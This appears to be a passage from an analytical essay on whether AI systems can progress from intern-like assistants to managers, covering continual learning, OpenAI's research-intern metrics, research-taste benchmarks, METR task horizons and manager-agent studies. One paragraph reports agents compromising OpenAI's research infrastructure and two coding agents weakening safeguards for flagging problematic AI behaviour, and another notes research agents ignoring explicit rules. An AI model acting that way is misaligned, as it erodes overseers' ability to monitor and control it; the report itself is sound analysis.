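Interns get better by doing the job. The programmer ezyang (2026) describes how a human developer slowly builds context by reading code, talking to people and doing projects. Someone could write all of this down for a model, but would have to do it again for every new project. The model's underlying abilities improve mainly when its developer releases a new version. Nielsen expected a new generation about every two years, each needing roughly ten times more computing power to train. Developers now release versions much more often. An upgrade is more like replacing the intern with a more capable stranger than promoting the intern. The record of good work belongs to the old version, so a careful employer has to go back to checking some of the work.

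People's abilities are also fairly even. A supervisor who sees an intern write a good briefing can assume the intern can also keep track of a meeting time. AI can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks no harder, a pattern Mollick calls the "jagged frontier". So an AI's success at one job is weaker evidence that it can do the next than a person's success would be. A general impression of talent, which wins many people their first promotion, is a poor guide to an AI's abilities.

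Unlike an intern, an AI worker can be copied. *AI & Humans* (2026) notes that a firm can add as many AI workers as it needs and start them all at once, and that the hard part is giving each of them something useful and different to do. If a firm establishes that one copy handles invoices reliably, it knows that every copy working under the same conditions will too, but all the copies also share any fault it missed.

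The comparison also fails on responsibility, though less obviously. It works for junior roles, because supervisors usually answer for an intern's mistakes, as they do for an AI system's. But a person who is promoted starts to answer for decisions, and can lose pay or a job over them. Ferrazzi and Smith insist that people remain accountable under all five of their models, including the one in which the agent is an expert. An AI system could therefore take over the rest of a manager's work, but a person would still have to be accountable for it.

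Calling AI an employee can make people supervise it less well. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which people caught 18% fewer errors when told that work came from an "AI employee" than when told it came from a chatbot. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a less attentive boss gives the subordinate more real authority. A firm that calls its software an employee may therefore give it some control even if the software is no better.

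### Patel's argument about learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based an argument about timing on language models' inability to learn from experience. Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which should have suited them well, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked, and he had no way to give a model that kind of experience.

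Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone. A student normally learns by playing, listening and adjusting. If the teacher instead sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote better instructions for the next one, who had never touched a saxophone either, no instructions would ever be good enough. Patel conceded that models learn within a session, and that after he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, their suggestions for the next paragraph improved. But the models lost this understanding when the session ended. Saving a summary helped only partly. A coding agent would undo an improvement it had worked out with him earlier because the summary had left out the reason for it.

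Patel concluded from this that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Two Anthropic researchers had disagreed, telling him that even if progress stalled, AI could automate such jobs within about five years because companies could collect training data for each task. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. After that he expected a sudden jump, since copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

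Two of the replies address the central issue. A co-author of AI 2027 gave even odds of this kind of learning by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. In his view, people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, does something similar. He thought models were just worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples. He also thought that in most useful tasks something other than learning was holding AI back, such as models simply getting confused.

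Greenblatt's reply points to a weakness in the saxophone story. Teaching a model to play may take an absurd number of failed students, but the developer only has to do it once, and then every copy can play. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objected that this advance training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job by themselves. That is a fair objection to people who expect such learning very soon, but a company might still sensibly pay for the training in the meantime.

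Management is a hard case for the once-for-all approach. Much of what a good manager knows is specific to one workplace, such as which two people shouldn't share a shift, and a developer can't train that into a model in advance. But Uber's app directed its drivers without such knowledge. Patel's argument is therefore a reason to expect a delay before AI runs varied teams, and it gives little reason to expect one where a firm has already made the work uniform.

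### Memory and continual learning by late 2026

Researchers call the missing ability "continual learning", meaning that a system keeps updating itself while in use. The direct way is to keep adjusting the model's internal connections, or weights. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, attempts to do this during use usually either cause "catastrophic forgetting", where new lessons overwrite old ones, or allow only tiny changes. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought learning through the weights closer than most people assume. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view of the problem, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more optimistic.

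Most practical work has gone into substitutes that don't change the model's weights. An agent can keep notes, write summaries and documentation, and load them at the start of the next session. It can also use a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure this in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, a million-token window holds about 33 working days, or more than half of a summer internship. Fifteen million tokens would hold 500 days. In practice, the method works less well than these figures suggest, because models use very long contexts less well than short ones and much of what people learn at work never gets written down.

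The results so far are mixed. *What is Memory-Augmented LLMs?* describes StateLM, a 2026 system in which the model reads, takes notes and deletes what it no longer needs. StateLM scored 52% on deep research tasks where standard models scored 5%. The same survey describes MemoryArena, a 2026 test on which agents with nearly perfect scores for recalling stored facts failed badly when a task ran over several sessions and each session depended on the one before. A manager's work is more like the second test. By late 2026, AI was no longer like a coworker who forgets everything, but even with good notes it was still some way short of a coworker with six months' experience.

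### Whether the comparison supports a date

It is tempting to read a timetable off a career. Aschenbrenner came close when he remarked that AI was progressing at "roughly 3x the pace of child development" and that this child had just graduated from high school. Suppose, arbitrarily, that people first become managers at 30. The comparisons then give these dates:

| Stages used | Implied speed | AI "turns 30" |
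|---|---|---|
| Preschooler in 2019, high-school graduate in 2023 (Aschenbrenner) | About 3 times human | 2027 |
| High-school graduate in 2023, college graduate in 2025 (Nielsen) | 2 times human | 2029 |
| Intern in 2023 (Mollick), intern in 2025 (Altman) | Zero | Never |

The last row is a joke, but its method is no worse than that of the other two. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but their job title stayed the same because it depended on how people used them.

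A deeper problem is that the length of a human career reflects things that don't apply to AI. Before they are promoted, people have to finish school, learn how a particular firm works, and wait for someone above them to leave. A model has already been trained on the textbooks when it starts work, and it doesn't need a vacancy. But if it can't learn from the work, it may not learn in five years what an attentive employee learns in one. So years in a human career don't convert to years of AI progress at a fixed rate, and a prediction based on them could be too early or too late.

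Aschenbrenner based his date of 2027 on the growth of computing, not on the school grades. He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms would together increase the effective computing behind the best models about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The grades only help readers picture that growth. To dispute the date, a critic has to dispute either the trend or the claim that more computing gives models the abilities a job needs.

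### Delegation grows as checked work proves reliable

The comparison is right about how trust grows. Ferrazzi and Smith describe a supervisor who inspects an intern's work closely, corrects it and "gradually expands its responsibilities". Mollick's four groups of tasks imply the same progression, from tasks that people delegate and check to tasks they no longer check.

How quickly this can happen depends on the checking. If a system gets a type of task wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* checked tasks in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*. So 300 correct results in a row are fairly good evidence that the error rate is under 1%, provided that the checks catch the errors, future tasks resemble past ones, and the model version has not changed.

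An intern might need a year to complete 300 assignments. Software agents can produce 300 small code changes very quickly, and automatic tests can check many of them, so a firm could reasonably give the agents more responsibility within weeks. A firm that dismisses twenty people a year would need fifteen years to assess 300 recommendations for dismissal, and even then it often wouldn't know whether a particular recommendation was right. An employer can give AI more responsibility without waiting for this evidence, as Amazon did with its Flex drivers, if its former managers are right.

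## From research intern to researcher inside AI laboratories

In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met the first target. If AI systems move from assisting people to directing them, AI laboratories are likely to be among the first places it happens. Nearly all the work there happens on computers, the staff know the agents' weaknesses, and the company can change the agents when they fall short.

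### What "under human direction" leaves out

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person "a few days". Someone must first choose the task and define it well enough to recognise an answer. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An AI system could therefore meet the definition without ever deciding what anyone works on, so the definition describes advisory AI, however hard the tasks are.

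The target for 2028 may be closer to the first one than the job titles suggest. OpenAI describes the future researcher as working "under human supervision". Directing work means deciding what it will be, while supervising it might only mean watching and stepping in when necessary. If OpenAI chose these words carefully, the change from direction to supervision would let the AI choose the experiments and perhaps the problems. But the September report sets no test for the 2028 system. It also declares the first target met without naming a pass mark, and the only task length its text gives a figure for is four to eight hours, which is shorter than "a few days".

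Human direction doesn't guarantee that agents do only what people ask. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. None of these agents was managing anybody, and people could still stop the work, but they had less control over the agents than the word "direction" implies.

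Not all of OpenAI's leaders are in a hurry to reach the second target. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published at about the same time as the September report. In it, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. So OpenAI might be able to build an automated researcher by 2028 but choose, or be required, to do less than it could.

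### Agent workdays and human steering

Until June 2026, people in OpenAI's research organisation worked more total hours than its agents. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, defining a workday as eight hours.

Running time is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did. An agent that makes no progress all day adds as much to the total as one that spends the day fixing a serious bug. But agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A productive agent-workday could therefore contain several days of human work, so the ratio of 3.1 could overstate or understate the agents' contribution.

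Spending grew even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that several things can raise these figures, including a switch to more expensive models. It also reports a survey in which the median researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents.

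How often the agents need help matters more for their chances of promotion. Steering means a person intervenes while an agent is working, such as by telling it that it has misread the goal. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had steered the agent at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

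The company returned to the subject on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes gives its main estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human intervention at all:

| Tasks | Period | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
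| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code for running finished models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

Some of the remaining tasks presumably succeeded after a person stepped in. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the coding tasks in the last row, which the estimate doesn't support. For managers, though, a task that succeeds after three interventions is quite different from one the agent completes alone, because the interventions keep them from turning their attention elsewhere.

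The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is large, but it doesn't reflect ability alone. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Assigning more of the tasks that agents are known to do well would raise the success rate even with the same model, while assigning more ambitious tasks would lower it and hide some of the agents' improvement. I would expect both to happen in a laboratory where people use agents all day, and the totals can't separate the two effects.

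The gap between 79% and 25% fits the "jagged frontier" in the report's title. The 79% is weak evidence of progress toward management, even though monitoring is one of a manager's functions. A training run continuously produces numbers that show its condition, whereas people may hide problems from a manager.

### Six phases of research

To find out what researchers were using agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a list of research activities drawn up by the research group Epoch AI. It has six phases:

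1. **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training and tests, and look after the hardware.
5. **Analyse** experiments, models and other people's work.
6. **Communicate** findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

In January 2026 most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning, the phase that most resembles management, was still a minimal share of the output and the smallest of any phase.

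This finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI measured the share in tokens, which reflect the length of the output. A program may take 50,000 tokens, while advice to abandon the whole project may take 50. If researchers always followed that advice, the agents would have most of the real authority even though planning was a minimal share of their output. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, though it comes from the people in question. How they spent their own time is also better evidence. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment work, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, the biggest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff transfers, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, which all sound like decisions that people made.

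Agents now give some of the advice that colleagues used to give one another. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical-support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. But a researcher who asks an agent about a crashed run is still free to ignore the answer.

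As agents speed up some phases of research, the remaining phases take up a larger share of researchers' time. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if agents do a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. Suppose that deciding and other human work take 20% of a project. Even if agents do the other 80% a hundred times faster, the project is only about 4.8 times faster, and the human work now takes up about 96% of its duration. Researchers in that position would do little except choose, judge and approve, so they would become managers before the agents did.

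Evidence from a second laboratory, Anthropic, also suggests that the overall pace has increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. A twofold acceleration would also be compatible with people making hardly any of the important decisions or all of them.

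### AI that chooses the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tests one kind of research decision. To measure judgment separately from coding ability, it splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result, and then the Researcher picks the next experiment. The Researcher never writes or sees the code. Its role is a little like that of a senior scientist directing an assistant, although two further AI systems check the messages in each direction.

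The eight tasks include selecting training data and adapting a model to a purpose. Each run can use one high-end processor for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and limits, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

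The main score is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

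That is an impressive result, since the model had to beat the best of the people who tried each task. But while models were getting much faster at reaching an expert's result, their final results were improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, and found that it had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

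None of the 540 submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature, though many adjusted or combined known methods and some changed a component. The human experts' submissions didn't contain a new component either. Of these, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined existing parts and 8% modified a part. Forty hours on one processor may be a poor setting for invention.

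The tasks leave out a more important decision, which is what problem to work on. In every run, Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problem and written a program to score the answers. They count picking problems worth solving as part of research taste, but say TasteVal doesn't measure it. Of OpenAI's six phases, the test covers much of designing and analysing but very little of deciding.

### AI that has to find its own way

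Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents more freedom and got a much worse result. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. They then gave leading AI agents these questions, thousands of dollars of credits and computing, and six days to produce a paper. The same researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and unambiguously rejected both.

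The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of tests on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviews of their drafts included many of the objections the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half their credits unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the money. They also ignored explicit rules about paper length and how long to spend exploring.

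Several of these are management failures. Each agent had only itself to manage, and it still handled its budget, deadline, plan and feedback badly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the questions, so we can't tell from the study how a capable human newcomer would have done in six days. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI progress will be explosive, and it recruited collaborators with other views. These collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into an early conclusion. The software that handles the model's notes and schedule might also have caused some of the problems, and the team plans to try improving it.

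### Why the two results differ

Both studies test AI on AI research. In TasteVal it comes out ahead of experts, while in the open-ended study it fails outright. I don't think these results conflict. In TasteVal the Researcher gets a score after each successful experiment, and scoring usually takes no more than ten minutes, so a bad choice soon leads to a bad score. In the open-ended study the agents had to decide for themselves what a good result would look like, and reviewers read the paper only after the agents had finished. The standards also differ, because TasteVal measures how quickly a model reaches a result, while the reviewers had to decide whether a paper was good enough.

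*TasteVal* contains an experiment that connects the two. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantaged the models because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, withholding the score moved the results toward those of the open-ended study.

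In the logs of both studies, the AI also misjudged how much a result should change its conclusions. The people with the strongest runs in TasteVal first measured how much results vary by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. The agents in the open-ended study abandoned promising directions on thin evidence. This weakness matters less when an agent can get its next score in ten minutes.

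Most other tests of judgment have had results similar to those of the open-ended study. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's latest round of tests, which included tasks without an automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

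Earlier in the year, Anthropic compared models with experienced safety researchers on 92 pairs of research proposals. It estimated that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Its model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. I would put less weight on this study because models score well by predicting what people did, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

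### How long until AI can do a month's work?

Most forecasts of automated researchers rely on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure of this, called the task horizon. It is how long a task can take skilled people before an AI system's success rate on it falls below a stated level, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has the AI system attempt each task several times. It fits a curve to the success rates, which fall as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

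The horizon has grown faster than the people who measure it expected. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was "much too conservative". METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts its horizon at 16 hours or more.

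These figures are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but according to its title, measurement is getting harder.

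There are two common estimates of the growth rate. METR found in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 131 days since 2023, or roughly every seven months and every four. Newsroom America also gives four months for the original plot. With a constant doubling time, the wait is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting length).

Take twenty working days, about a month in a job, as the target. From one working day the horizon has to grow 20-fold, and log₂ 20 is 4.3. That means 4.3 doublings, which take 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower. The starting point matters almost as much as the rate:

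| Starting horizon | Doublings to 20 working days | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, spring 2026) | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 8 hours (the worked example) | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 2 hours (OpenAI's researchers' tasks, unaided) | 6.3 | 25 months | 44 months |

The last row is a rough inference from OpenAI's November figures. If agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, they would reach 50% at a little over two hours. This isn't a proper task horizon, since researchers choose the tasks and may step in when an agent would have succeeded anyway. But moving from METR's tidy tasks to the work of a real laboratory is enough to lower the estimate from 16 hours to 2, which is three doublings, or a year at the faster rate.

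OpenAI's two dates are 18 months apart. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as it has recently, it would grow from three working days to about 68 in that time. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 18. If an automated researcher is a system that can do a month of research at a time, March 2028 is plausible at the recent rate but may be slightly too early at the long-run rate. However, OpenAI hasn't defined it that way, and neither trend is certain to continue.

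### Why a longer task is not a higher position

A system with a time horizon of twenty days might still work like an intern, only on longer assignments. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with the goal supplied, and a program can check success on most of them. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, and notes that most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

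Human working time is also an odd unit for measuring decisions about goals. A research director might take ten minutes to cancel a project and a year to find out whether that was right. Measured by working time, the decision is a ten-minute task, well within the horizon of a 2025 model. But it is difficult because it requires knowledge of the project, the people and the alternatives, which the horizon does not measure.

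A manager's week contains many such short decisions, but METR doesn't add short tasks together. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Running a team is a long task in that sense, since Thursday's assignment depends on what went wrong on Tuesday. So a longer horizon is probably necessary for managing varied work, but it isn't enough.

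Longer tasks can still shift real authority, even if nobody decides that they should. A researcher who assigns a two-hour task has settled nearly everything about it. An agent working for twenty days would have to choose which results to believe, which approaches to drop and when to stop, and the researcher would mainly see the work it kept. This happened on a small scale in the open-ended study, where the agents dropped their best ideas on the first day, and a supervisor who read only the finished papers might never have known about them. Once agents take on tasks that long, researchers could still have the formal right to set the research direction but much less control over it than they had in 2026.

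Directing people would be a further step. In TasteVal, the Researcher instructed a Coder that had no other work and did not assess whether the experiment was worthwhile. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, it scored 0.80, against 0.84 with a separate Coder, so having a Coder to direct made no measurable difference. A human research assistant might have objected that the experiment would waste a week, and the Researcher would then have needed to work out whether the assistant was right.

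## Tests of whether AI can plan, assign and follow up work

Unlike the Researcher in *TasteVal*, most managers have several workers with different skills, and some tasks can't start until others finish. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) proposed managing such a team as a challenge for AI research and released a simulated workplace for testing AI systems on it.

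### The manager agent and its graph of tasks

A manager agent receives a goal from a person, the "stakeholder", and runs the work from there. Masters and colleagues list five things it must be able to do:

1. **Structure the work**, by turning a vague goal into concrete tasks.
2. **Assign workers**, human or AI, according to their skills and availability.
3. **Monitor and coordinate**, by tracking progress and clearing bottlenecks.
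4. **Adapt the plan** when something unexpected happens or priorities change.
5. **Communicate with the stakeholder**, so that the person can step in.

The stakeholder still sets the goals but no longer approves most decisions, so the agent is past level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The agent keeps its plan as a graph. Each task is a point, and an arrow from one task to another means the second must wait for the first. The agent can add, remove or split tasks and redraw the arrows as the work goes on. In one test run, where the goal was a report on whether a bank held enough capital, it split one task into five and added an arrow so that workers would define what data they needed before anybody extracted it.

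The agent matches workers to tasks by comparing what a task requires with a short description of each worker's skills. It can also see who is free and what they cost. A skill description doesn't show whether someone is reliable or gets on with the team, and Masters and colleagues say that how to work this out from a few interactions is an unsolved problem.

In the formal model, the workplace is a partially observable stochastic game, in which several decision-makers act at once, each with its own aims and incomplete information, and chance affects what happens. The state has five parts: the task graph, the workers, their messages, the work produced so far, and how much the stakeholder cares about things like cost, speed and quality. The agent sees the graph and the messages, but it may have to guess the stakeholder's priorities and may not see the work unless it asks. Workers can put their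 own tasks ahead of the team's goal.

### GPT-5 as a manager

The simulated workplace, MA-Gym, has 20 projects, including a product recall, an airline launch and a workforce restructuring. Its workers are AI agents and simulated people. Masters and colleagues tested three versions of a manager using OpenAI's GPT-5, and ran each version five times on every project. One version picked its type of action at random, one reasoned step by step about what to do next, and one assigned every task at the start and then left the team alone. All scores run from 0 to 1.

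| How GPT-5 managed | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning at each step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigning everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The manager that did the least after the start achieved the most goals. Masters and colleagues suggest that the managers' interventions sometimes did harm. The step-by-step manager also lost time because tasks had to wait for simulated people to finish earlier ones, and its projects averaged 46.9 simulated hours. But it was better at meeting constraints such as deadlines and required sign-offs, especially in projects with a lot of documents and auditing.

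The step-by-step manager got 80% of the tasks in its graph done but scored only 0.31 on goals, so anyone who counted only finished tasks would have thought these projects were going well. Either the workers did many tasks badly or the graph contained the wrong tasks.

Masters and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4.1. Across the set of 100 runs, GPT-5 split tasks 217 times and added 234 dependencies, while GPT-4.1 split tasks 15 times and added 9 dependencies. GPT-5 achieved more goals, but was little better at respecting constraints or dealing with the stakeholder. It also followed up less. It made about 29 assignments per run but sent only about two messages, and it checked on status roughly once every seven runs. GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages and checked on status eight times as often.

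Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably plan better. Another AI model judged whether each of most deliverables was complete, so the scores are only as reliable as its judgments. A newer benchmark, *ClawArena-Team* (2026), tests how well a model creates, equips and schedules a team of sub-agents across 41 scenarios. It scores results by running them, which avoids relying on an AI judge, but its teams include no real or simulated people.

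### A plan that fails after a good start

To see why follow-up matters, suppose a medical practice has to complete three tasks to switch to new software by 17:00. A manager agent directs two people, Priya and Tom, and can do one of the tasks itself.

| Task | Who does it | Hours | Planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates from the patient list | Priya | 4 | 9:00–13:00 |
| Move the clean list into the new system | The agent | 1 | 13:00–14:00 |
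| Write a guide for staff | Tom | 5 | 9:00–14:00 |

The only dependency is that the agent can't move the list until it is clean. Only one person can edit the list at a time. This is a good plan, with the right people on each task and three hours to spare.

At 10:00 a receptionist goes home ill, and the practice's human supervisor sends Priya to the front desk until 14:00. Nobody tells the agent. The list needs three more hours of work, so if the agent waits for Priya to finish it, the agent can't start until 17:00 and will finish an hour late.

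The agent can still rescue the plan by giving the list to Tom at any time up to 13:00. He then has enough time for both jobs, and everything is ready at exactly 17:00. But an agent that assigned all the work at nine o'clock may not check again until the list fails to arrive at 13:00. If it then messages Priya and waits half an hour for an answer, it will be too late to reassign the work.

Even an agent that notices a problem in time needs to know things that aren't in the graph. Tom and Priya may both have "administration" as their skill description, but perhaps only Priya knows which of two patients called J. Evans has moved house. Checking on her every ten minutes would have revealed the problem early, but people don't want to be managed that way.

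A human overseer might not catch such a mistake either. In Mittal, Neville and colleagues' *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 experienced users of AI agents rated ways that agents mishandle delegated work. The failures they considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice.

In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026) had three teams at a digital agency build the same web page over three two-week periods. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning for the first team, which carried out the plan without any say in it. The second team planned without AI. The third started from Claude's draft plan but had to meet to look for risks Claude had missed.

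| | AI plans | People plan | Both plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time (hours) | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Share of work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Time to recover from a change by the client (hours) | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Total cost, including rework | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

Claude chose styling software that was incompatible with components the client required, and its plan did not mention the problem. The team found out 60% of the way through connecting them, and spent 7.2 hours repairing work it had already marked as complete. The team that planned without AI had foreseen the problem and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it.

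Caraeni and colleagues conclude that people should lead the search for risks. Their evidence is suggestive, but only one team used each method, and they designed the joint method after seeing how the other two had gone. The team with the AI plan never discussed it, so its members might have missed the same problem if a human manager had given them a finished plan. The AI plan also cost the least even after rework, though only by $43. A firm concerned mainly with cost could reasonably keep using it, although the client preferred the jointly planned page without knowing which team had built which.

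### Human Tool and the person as a callable resource

If an AI manager lacks something that a person knows, it could ask them. Agents already use software through standard interfaces, such as the Model Context Protocol, which describe what a tool does and what information it needs. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a similar interface for people in *Human Tool*. The AI runs the project and calls on a person when it needs their judgment, knowledge or permission.

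The system first gets a profile of the person from a questionnaire with eight multiple-choice questions. Three cover capabilities, such as creativity and professional skill, and three cover the information the person has, including private knowledge and how clear their own preferences are. The last two are about authority, meaning how the person wants to divide decisions with the AI and how much personal information they will share. In the example profile, a traveller called Alice leaves most decisions to the AI but makes the major ones herself, and will share only the minimum information necessary.

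The AI then breaks the goal into tasks and subtasks, and labels each as work for itself or for the person. The person gets a subtask if it needs creativity, expertise, private information, action in the outside world or someone to take responsibility.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned a trip within a budget, and half wrote a story outline. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary chatbot that they had to direct themselves. Both ran on GPT-4o, and the order varied between participants.

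Travel plans made with Human Tool met an average of 86.7% of the requirements, compared with 72.7% for those made with the chatbot. Human raters preferred the stories written with Human Tool in 61% of comparisons and those written with the chatbot in 37%. Writers reported less mental effort with Human Tool, but the reduction for travellers was not statistically significant. One participant said the chatbot imposed a "management burden", but some felt "carried along" by Human Tool's guidance.

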